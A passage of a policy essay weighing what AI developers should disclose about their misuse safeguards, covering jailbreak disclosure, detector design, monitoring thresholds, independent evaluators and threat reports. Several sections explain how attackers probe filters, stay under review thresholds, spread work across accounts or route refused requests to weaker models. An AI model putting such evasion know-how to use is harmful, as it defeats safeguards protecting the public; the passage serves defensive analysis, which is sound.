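There is some evidence that such knowledge helps. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a program that can both write fake news and detect it. When its makers threw out the fake articles that the detector caught, it did worse on the remaining ones unless they retrained it on many new examples. An attacker with a copy of a detector could filter his output the same way. In the honeypot test described earlier, specific clues in an AI agent's instructions made it much better at recognizing decoys. The clues were not in its training data, so the test doesn't show how much a model would remember from a public report.

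Attackers can learn a good deal about a defense even if nothing about it is published. If a filter refuses a request immediately, the user can change the wording and try again, much as an intruder probes a firewall. Secrecy better protects a system that silently records suspicious requests for later review. When the company eventually closes the account, the user may not know what gave him away.

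Another reply follows from Kerckhoffs's principle. The developer can publish the general method and keep secret only the parts she can easily replace. Suppose a company reviews any account that makes more than 20 suspicious requests a day. Once attackers know the number, they can stop at 20. If the company instead reviews 5 percent of all sessions at random, it can publish that figure. An attacker who needs 50 sessions still has a 92 percent chance that the company will review at least one. This works only if reviewers recognize misuse and the attacker can't spread his work over accounts that the company never connects.

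Developers can take a similar approach to training data. They can publish the kinds of tests they run and the results, but withhold the test questions and replace them regularly. They can also remove their own reports from their training data. This only partly helps, because other people will quote and discuss the reports, and other developers may not remove them.

A developer could also show its methods privately to outside experts, who might find flaws without informing attackers. However, each additional reader could leak the material, and the public would have to trust the experts' judgment. Complete secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether a detector is good. Swire warns that government agencies and companies with market power tend to hide more than is good for society. An AI developer with an ineffective monitoring system would be tempted to do the same.

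### Three questions before publishing a detail

These cases suggest that the decision to publish a detail of a defense should depend on how easily attackers can probe the defense, how quickly its owner can change it, and whether outsiders find flaws that the owner misses.

The answers to the first two questions determine how much publication helps attackers. Publishing a detail gives them a head start, which lasts until they would have discovered the detail anyway or the owner changes it, whichever comes first. The times in this table are invented.

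| Detail | Time for attackers to discover it unaided | Time for the owner to change it | Head start from publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firewall's rules | 3 days | 30 days | 3 days |
| The alarm threshold in a silent monitoring system | 60 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| A weakness in master-key locks | 5 years | 10 years | 5 years |

Secrecy is most valuable when attackers learn slowly and the owner changes the defense slowly. An owner who can change a setting quickly may do even better by publishing each setting only after replacing it.

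The first column is hard to estimate. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, warns that defenders who underestimate how much attackers learn will make bad decisions, for example by assuming that an attack will take weeks to work out. Swire agrees that such estimates are often difficult. A defender who makes this mistake will rely on a secret that attackers already know.

The answer to the third question determines what the owner gains. If 200 outside experts examine a design and each has a 1 percent chance of noticing a particular flaw, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will find it. With only three experts, the chance is 3 percent. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people actually study it and the developers fix what they find.

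An AI company may have to answer these questions separately for different parts of the same safeguard. Users can easily test which requests a model refuses, so the company gives away little by publishing its rules on refusals. A jailbreak that it hasn't yet fixed is more like the master-key weakness, and whoever finds it should normally tell the company first. The threshold at which the company reviews an account can stay secret, since outsiders can check whether the monitoring works without knowing the current threshold.

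## What AI developers publish about their safeguards

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers its most capable model in two versions. Claude Fable is open to anyone and has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos is the same model with some of those safeguards relaxed, and organizations must apply to use it. Anthropic described the arrangement publicly at the launch in June 2026. According to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable when a request touches on certain topics. Anthropic warned that this would sometimes happen to harmless requests and put the average at under 5 percent of sessions. It kept the two versions when it released *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) in November.

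### What the companies reveal and redact

Developers usually release a major model with a system card, a long report on its abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains how the company detects attempts to use the models for hacking. A probe examines the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags conversations related to cybersecurity. A second AI model then reads the flagged conversations, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block. Anthropic describes jailbreaking these safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

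OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes a similar two-stage filter for biology. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) note in *Blueprints of Trust* that Google relied more on shorter model cards and separate safety documents for developers. They warn that these differences in format make it hard for customers to compare products.

Anthropic also publishes its general rules in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which lists dangerous abilities that a model might acquire and the protections that each would require. The company promises to publish regular risk reports, redacting details such as its training methods and the organizations it works with. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a detailed appendix on how the company monitors its staff's use of its models.

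Anthropic says it redacts parts of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of safety goals, to protect its intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. All full-time employees can read the full version, as can the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. With so many readers, the redactions probably protect details better over months than over years.

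### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, which thresholds they use and how they apply protections. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

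The act lets developers make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

Companies can choose to sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give regulators their safety framework and a report on each model. They publish only summaries of these documents, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

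Anthropic uses a single document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to explain how it meets both sets of rules. Anthropic published it in December 2025.

Neither set of rules requires a developer to publish the design of its detectors or a list of jailbreaks that still work. But a large developer in California can't keep its safeguards entirely secret, so it can only choose how much detail to give.

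### Deciding item by item

The entries in this table are judgments based on the evidence in earlier sections, not measurements.

| Item | Deterrent value | Exploitable detail | Who else needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a safeguard exists | Some, if attackers hear of it | Very little | Users whose requests it blocks |
| How well it did in tests | High, if attackers believe it | Little, unless the results are bad | Customers and regulators |
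| Which requests it blocks | Some | Little, because anyone can test it | Security and biology researchers |
| What triggers a review of an account | Little | High until the developer changes it | Regulators and assessors |
| How the detector works | Little | Grows with the amount of detail | Researchers and other developers |
| Flaws still open | None | Very high | Any developer whose models share them |
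| Flaws already fixed | Little | Low, unless other models share them | Customers, regulators and researchers |

Announcing that a safeguard exists can reduce both an attacker's chance of success and what he expects to gain. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, because the detector consistently routes such tasks to the weaker model. An attacker who believes this has no reason to choose Fable over Opus 4.8, though he may still choose another company's model.

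Test results are more persuasive than an announcement without them, but they are easy to misread. Fable 5 was unavailable for part of June 2026 because of a jailbreak. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned with a filter that blocked the jailbreak technique in "over 99% of cases".

Suppose 1 attempt in 100 gets through a company's filter and each attempt is independent. An attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If each blocked attempt also carries a 10 percent chance that the company closes his account, his chance of getting through before he loses the account is only about 9 percent. With ten accounts, it rises to about 62 percent. Readers can therefore learn little about the whole defense from a figure for the filter alone, and they can't use a figure for one attack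 technique to predict how well another will work.

Developers should also publish how many attempts their testers made. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 percent, since at that rate all 300 would fail about 5 percent of the time.

Bad results can be worth publishing too. Anthropic discloses that Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's recent models did. Customers learn from this that they may need their own checks, without attackers finding out which requests will work.

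A month after the launch, Anthropic published a long list of what Fable 5's cyber filter was and was not meant to block. The list has four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the filter should always block.
- High-risk uses that attackers and professionals share, such as breaking into a system to test it. The filter should block these until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users.
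- Low-risk uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these but still blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.
- Benign uses, such as fixing known flaws, which the filter should allow but sometimes blocks by mistake.

Attackers can test refusals themselves, so the list mainly helps honest users, who make nearly all the requests. If the filter interrupts 5 percent of a million sessions and one session in 10,000 is malicious, at least 49,900 of the 50,000 interruptions affect honest users. A security engineer who knows the rules can use another model or apply for access to Mythos.

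Publishing the rules also lets users see when they change. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent because too many harmless requests were triggering them. It named virology and toxicology among the areas it still restricted (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

Whether a developer should publish a threshold depends on what it triggers. Anthropic's policy calls for stronger protections once a model can significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic harm. Regulators can hold the company to that threshold, and an attacker can't exploit it. But the number of suspicious requests that triggers a review of an account should stay secret, as the previous section explained.

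The case for publishing a detector's design is weaker than the case for publishing its rules, since a probe they don't understand will deter few attackers. But other developers can copy a good design from an outline, and researchers can look for mistakes in it. Anthropic publishes slightly more than an outline, revealing, for example, that it weighted the second model's training toward long tasks, where it expects the most serious abuse. An attacker might infer that the detector was trained less on shorter tasks. Anthropic could have given such details only to outside experts.

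Developers should keep a flaw secret until they fix it, but after that attackers gain much less from reading about it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in the August risk report that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had failed to run on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Nobody could exploit the gap by the time Anthropic published this, but customers and regulators learned that a safeguard can be missing from part of a system for eleven months. They couldn't have learned this from a description of how the filters work.

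Such disclosures are embarrassing, so companies may make too few. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose giving every fixed safety flaw a public identification number, as the software industry does for security flaws. Customers could then check whether a developer had fixed a particular problem, and an empty list from a large developer would look suspicious.

### Removing the knowledge instead

A developer can also try to keep a model from acquiring an ability, whereas the safeguards above try to stop people from using one it already has. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro and said so publicly. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent.

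Moonshot gave attackers little help by announcing this. A jailbreak can get a model to use knowledge it has but can't supply knowledge it lacks, so the safeguard still works when attackers know about it.

This matters most for a model that people can download, because the developer has no control over their copies. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has been available to download since November.

The protection is limited, though. The model's test score was still nearly nine-tenths of what it had been, and its predecessor had scored only 33 percent. Someone with enough skill and computing power could also train a downloaded copy on the missing material, and would know from the announcement what to add. Removing data may work better for narrow subjects, such as producing a particular toxin, than for hacking, which uses the same skills as ordinary programming.

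### The dispute over jailbreaks

Outside researchers find many of the flaws that developers must decide whether to disclose. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that these researchers often have no good way to report what they find. Both have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to developers and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers.

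OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must first be accepted into these bounty programs and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, responses, findings and communications.

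Other companies offer less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programs they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to this silence, because acknowledging a report creates a record that could later show the company knew of the danger.

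Keeping an attack technique secret is easy to defend before a fix. After the fix, the best security argument for secrecy is that the technique may still work on other companies' models, but the agreements don't clearly allow researchers to warn those companies.

Suppose a jailbreak works on models from two developers, and one can fix it in two weeks and the other in six. If the researcher tells both at once and publishes after eight weeks, readers can't use it against either. If a confidentiality agreement stops the researcher from telling the second developer, that developer's model stays vulnerable until someone else finds the flaw, and that person may be an attacker. Attackers could realistically find such jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of broadly effective jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using only combinations of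 public techniques.

Google objects that a reporting program is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long, cross-disciplinary work. If fixes do take that long, a deadline of a few months would often pass before a fix was ready. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 modestly supports their view, since it was ready about three weeks after the launch. But the filter addressed a single technique, and a general weakness might take much longer to fix.

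The episode behind that filter shows what can happen when there is no agreed way to judge a jailbreak. Within days of Fable 5's launch, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw it over an alleged jailbreak that affected a narrow set of cyber tasks. Also in June, Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, reported Anthropic's response to a researcher who had shared examples of a jailbreak. Anthropic said that some of the responses did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It also reviewed recent use and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain dangerous material. These conclusions may well be right, but they are Anthropic's assessment of its own product.

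After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The channel covers only cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, and Anthropic does not pay for reports. Anthropic has written that a researcher with no well-paid legitimate channel may be tempted to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

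The company also drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools he already has?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How easily can someone who knows the technique turn it into a working attack?
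- How easily can an attacker discover the technique?

They add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. If the answer to the first question is "not at all", the jailbreak is a 0 regardless of the rest.

Severity can therefore change even if the model doesn't. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak scores 0. Publication can raise the score. On the fourth question, a jailbreak scores 0 while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, but it receives the full score once it is public.

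A common scale doesn't make the scoring independent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to let outside experts hear appeals and to publish how often managers overrule those experts. They also propose confidentiality agreements that keep dangerous responses and exact prompts secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

In the longer run, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, alert every affected developer and publish statistics on how long fixes take. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released a tool called FLARE-AI that sends reports about AI systems into the center's process, though developers don't have to cooperate.

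### Letting outsiders vouch for a safeguard

AI companies have begun to use outside inspectors, like the banks with certified vaults in the earlier example. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It has instead given a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's.

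Anthropic cannot veto the six evaluators' published conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic wanted to keep the evidence from competitors, not attackers, so the case is only an indirect test of how outsiders might vouch for misuse safeguards.

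OpenAI announced its own program, which covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its agreement. Transluce will spend six weeks studying OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception. It takes no payment and controls its report's conclusions. OpenAI approves the staff, decides what they can see and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

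Transluce plans to reveal which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers can then discount a favorable report if the assessors saw too little. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organizations but points out that OpenAI's chief executive had promised evaluators the same access as employees.

An assessor's approval is stronger evidence that a safeguard is strong if the assessor rarely approves weak ones. Suppose an attacker thinks a safeguard has a 50 percent chance of being strong. If the assessor approves 95 percent of strong safeguards and 20 percent of weak ones, an approval should raise the attacker's estimate to 83 percent. If the assessor depends on the company and approves 70 percent of weak ones, an approval should raise the estimate only to 58 percent.

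Payment is a problem when developers fund the evaluation of their own safeguards. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture for work that includes testing its safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic concedes money from a common pool or the government would be better. Anthropic also notes that no standards exist yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

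Assessors could be most useful for silent monitoring, which outsiders can't test for themselves. An assessor could plant simulated misuse in a sample of conversations and publish the share the company caught, without revealing how it detected them. Attackers would then learn roughly how likely they are to be caught.

### Bluffing misleads more than attackers

A developer could also claim to have safeguards it lacks. Users would quickly expose a false claim about a filter once they tested it, but a false claim about silent monitoring could go undetected for much longer.

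But a developer can't make such a claim to attackers alone. If it falsely says that it reviews every conversation for signs of bioterrorism, a university that gives the model to its students may decide it needs no checks of its own, and a regulator may turn its attention to another company. The bluff may deter some attackers, but it may also remove protections that might have caught the rest.

Misleading the public about safeguards may also be illegal. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their frontier models or how they manage those risks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Large developers also may not misrepresent whether they follow their published frameworks. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI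 over safety incidents* that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law by Anthropic and OpenAI, and had reportedly asked for documents about their safeguards. A subpoena doesn't show that either company has misled anyone, but investigators may compare the companies' public claims with their internal records.

Full-time Anthropic employees can also compare the company's public roadmap with the unredacted version, so a false claim in the public version would stay hidden only if all of them kept quiet. A redaction depends much less on their silence, because an employee who notices one has no lie to expose.

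## Public reports on disrupted AI misuse

AI companies also publish threat reports, which describe people they caught misusing their models. OpenAI began publishing them in February 2024, when it closed accounts linked to state-backed hackers after an investigation with Microsoft. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* covered ten cases. OpenAI has since added shorter reports on one or two operations each, including a report in October 2026.

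Anthropic issued reports in March, August and November 2025. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda and weapons development.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group published its first analysis of AI misuse in January 2025, and its November 2026 analysis was at least the sixth. The May edition, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), draws on misuse of the company's Gemini models and on the work of Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that investigates break-ins. Mandiant's work lets Google see some attacks from the victim's side, whereas Anthropic says it loses sight of a propaganda campaign once the material leaves its platform.

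### What the reports reveal

Three cases from Anthropic's September report show how much the details vary:

| Case | How Anthropic noticed | What it did | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | A tip from OpenAI | Removed the account and built new detections | What the detections look for |
| Russian espionage | Not stated | Stopped the activity and published technical clues | How it found the group |
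| A platform for virus researchers | A filter blocked a request | Banned accounts and told other AI companies and governments | The country and the institutions |

In the Kenyan case, one person had Claude write batches of 50 posts that looked like the opinions of ordinary citizens. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Anthropic found no sign that the posts reached real people outside the network, and it never learned who was behind them.

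The Russian group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It hijacked hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests' devices, a method Microsoft had described publicly in July 2026. Anthropic's findings match public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group that security companies have written about for years.

The third case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of researchers hidden access to American models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Anthropic does not claim that these researchers meant harm.

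OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) gives a little more detail about how an investigation started. Investigators began with some AI-generated social media posts and eventually found a supposed think tank in Israel, which had a website of copied academic work and an index that rated Russia favorably. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

The companies usually describe their detection methods only vaguely. Anthropic's September report covers nine influence operations. It says that outside tips led to two of them and that Anthropic's own detections or investigations uncovered the other seven, but it doesn't explain what revealed the actors in those seven.

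### Which cases the companies choose

Anthropic says the cases it reports are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse". The company says on its methods page, *Threat Intelligence*, that it shares findings with governments, partners and the public "when relevant". Readers therefore can't tell from the reports how common a kind of misuse is or whether it is increasing.

Broader samples give a different impression from case studies. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic also analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That sample is much less selective than a handful of case studies, but it still leaves out everyone the company failed to catch.

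A company may also prefer to publish cases that suit its interests. Anthropic reports that it found no misuse of its best-protected models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one attempt to copy their abilities. It also devotes a long section to Chinese competitors it accuses of training their models on Claude's answers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two campaigns, one of which blamed AI data centers for higher electricity prices, a complaint that could hurt OpenAI's business. These accounts may be accurate, but a company has less reason to publicize a case that makes its safeguards look bad.

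Even so, Anthropic publishes some failures. For example, Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian actor but was less consistent when he split the work into smaller tasks.

### How a report might change what attackers do

By the time a report comes out, the company has usually banned the accounts already. To learn what publicity adds, researchers have to separate its effects from those of the ban. A report could act on attackers in several ways, each of which should leave different traces:

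| Possible effect | What researchers would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Attackers think they are more likely to be caught | Misuse also falls among people the report doesn't mention, including on other companies' models |
| The actor loses his tools | He pauses and returns with new domains and malware, while other attackers carry on as before |
| Other defenders learn what to look for | They find related accounts or block attacks by using the published clues |
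| Imitators learn a technique | It spreads faster than similar techniques that the company kept private |
| The actor learns what gave him away | He returns after changing the behavior in the report and little else |
| He moves to a model that nobody monitors | He disappears from monitored models, but his attacks continue |

A single company can't easily tell whether an actor has given up, moved elsewhere or started hiding better, because in each case the actor disappears from its records.

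Suppose a company bans 100 actors, 50 of them come back, and it recognizes 60 percent of those who return, or 30. Now suppose it also publishes a report, from which the actors learn to hide better. Again 50 return, but the company recognizes only 40 percent of them, or 20. It might conclude that the report had cut the number of returning attackers by a third, even though the same number returned and were just harder to find.

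A fair test would need outside data and a comparison group. The company could ban every actor, privately warn other defenders about all of them, and randomly choose which cases to publish immediately and which to hold back for six months. Other AI companies and firms that investigate break-ins could then help look for each actor.

The test would have to be large. If 60 percent of actors returned without publicity and 40 percent with it, researchers would need about 100 cases in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic's September report describes only a few dozen cases and doesn't compare them with cases the company kept private.

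### What actors did after a ban

The available follow-ups mostly show what happened after a ban. The operator of the virus researchers' platform returned within days, and within weeks he was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic published the case months later.

Other actors had replacement accounts ready. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest campaign to copy Claude's reasoning. It says Alibaba had nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in one pool and quickly moved its traffic to a second pool when Anthropic banned them. A man in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news rotated through 29 accounts, and Anthropic expects him to try again.

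OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) also describes a returning actor, a propaganda operation probably from Russia. It was using ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. The Kenyan case began with a tip from OpenAI to Anthropic about someone who had likewise resurfaced on OpenAI's platform.

These cases show that a ban doesn't always stop a determined actor for long. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because companies notice the actors who return and may find them more interesting to write about.

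A ban can also come too late. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the account, but the finished system ran on local models and kept working.

If losing an account is the only penalty, a higher chance of detection will deter few attackers. Suppose an actor expects to make $10,000 from a fraud and would have to pay $200 to replace a banned account. If a report convinces him that his chance of a ban is 60 percent rather than 30, his expected cost rises from $60 to $120. Some actors pay even less. One activist hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen access keys, so the legitimate customers paid for his usage, which was recorded under their names.

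The possibility of arrest or public identification would matter more, and Anthropic passes information to governments. But an attacker who reads the reports closely may find them reassuring, because the same hacker got into at least 14 of the 42 organizations that Anthropic tracked as his targets.

### Burned tools and better-warned defenders

Security companies were exposing state hackers long before AI companies began closing accounts for misuse. In February 2013, the American firm Mandiant published *APT1*, which traced a hacking group to a unit of the Chinese army in Shanghai. Mandiant also released more than 3,000 technical clues, such as web domains and malware fingerprints, that other organizations could use to block the group.

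The group went quiet and removed many of its tools from victims' networks. The New York Times reported that by May the group was attacking many of the same victims again from new servers. Mandiant estimated that the group was working at 60 to 70 percent of its earlier level.

If the report had made the group's tools unusable without deterring the group, one would expect a pause of weeks or months and then a return with new servers. However, this is one case with no comparison group. Mandiant may also have missed some later activity, because the group had just learned which of its tools Mandiant could recognize.

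Public exposure seems to have had little effect in a more recent case. In February 2023, the journalists' network Forbidden Stories described a surveillance product sold by a company called S2T, based on a leaked brochure. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that it believes belonged to S2T or someone working for it. The account was being used to build a system that closely matched the one in the brochure.

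AI may shorten the pauses in attackers' operations after they are exposed. The Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware, rewrite it until they couldn't, and then prepare it for use. Replacing malware whose fingerprint has been published might take the group hours of computing time, whereas it might once have taken a programmer weeks. The group can also replace domains and stolen accounts, but its habits and choice of targets may be harder to change.

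The evidence that information helps other defenders is more direct. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russia's Wagner mercenary group, prompted Anthropic to look into a propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. The project's reporting also independently confirmed who was involved. OpenAI's tip led to the removal of the Kenyan account.

Much of this help doesn't require publication. Companies can share clues privately, as OpenAI did in the Kenyan case. After finding a network of fake dating apps, Anthropic published the operators' domains but told Apple and Google privately how the apps got past app-store reviews. A public report mainly adds a warning for defenders who aren't part of this private sharing, and attackers can read it too.

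### Do the reports teach imitators?

In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out much of a hacking campaign autonomously. By September 2026, it had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

That sequence is consistent with other attackers having learned from the report, but they could have learned from other sources. Free software such as PentAGI, which coordinates AI agents during an attack, gives anyone who downloads it many of the same tools. Models also improved over those ten months, and many attackers may have thought of the idea themselves. To show that the report was responsible, researchers would need to find attackers copying details that appeared only there.

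A scam case raises the same question. Anthropic (2025) included a romance-scam bot in its August report. In 2026 the company found what it calls a cousin of that case, a Chinese app studio that ran more than 4,700 AI personas on its dating apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks. But using a chatbot to flirt with strangers for money is obvious enough that no one would need a threat report to think of it.

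Readers probably learn the most from reports that explain how an attacker organized his work. Anthropic published diagrams of several attackers' workflows and a list of the reusable skills they had written for their AI agents. These can help defenders recognize similar attacks, but they also give moderately skilled attackers an outline to follow.

### Moving to other models

Anthropic has seen some actors choose a model because its safeguards were weaker. It says the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. The operator of the virus researchers' platform wrote software that automatically sent requests to more permissive models if Claude would refuse them. He tested it with forbidden requests, and the test failed if any reached Claude.

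This is good evidence of displacement, but refusals and bans caused the displacement, not publicity. The actors also did not always move out of the company's sight. Zhipu moved partly to another model that Anthropic monitors, which is how Anthropic knows about the switch.

In November 2026, three officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks carried out with AI agents. They said attackers were combining software meant for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). They named one program, Artex, as the main one attracting attention (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

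The account is consistent with displacement, since an attacker who wanted to avoid monitoring might well choose an open model. It doesn't prove displacement, because the officials didn't say that these attackers had previously used monitored models or had left because of bans or reports. The attackers may have been newcomers who started with open models because those were cheap and good enough. Anthropic and Google both published threat reports in September, when the officials say the rise began, but so many other things changed that autumn that the timing is weak evidence of displacement.

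Resold access also differs from access to an unmonitored model. A reseller often uses false or stolen accounts to pass customers' requests to a leading company's model. The company can still see the requests, though it may not know who is sending them. Anthropic caught one such reseller, which had more than a dozen unrelated customers.

Investigators could test for displacement by following particular groups. Johnson reports that the security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. If CrowdStrike could date each group's move to open models, it could check whether groups tended to move soon after a ban or a report about them, and whether similar groups moved just as often without either.

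The effect of displacing attackers depends on how much they lose by moving. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher planned experiments on bird flu using only Claude's weakest models, because filters blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the help he got was mostly clerical. An attacker in a case CrowdStrike described lost much less. He used an AI agent and very basic instructions to find and exploit a flaw at a healthcare organization in Argentina within 90 minutes. Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, said many attackers do well enough with older open models, whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

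Suppose an attacker could break into five of ten targets with the best monitored model and four with an open model. Driving the attacker to the open model would prevent one break-in, but the developer would no longer see the other four.
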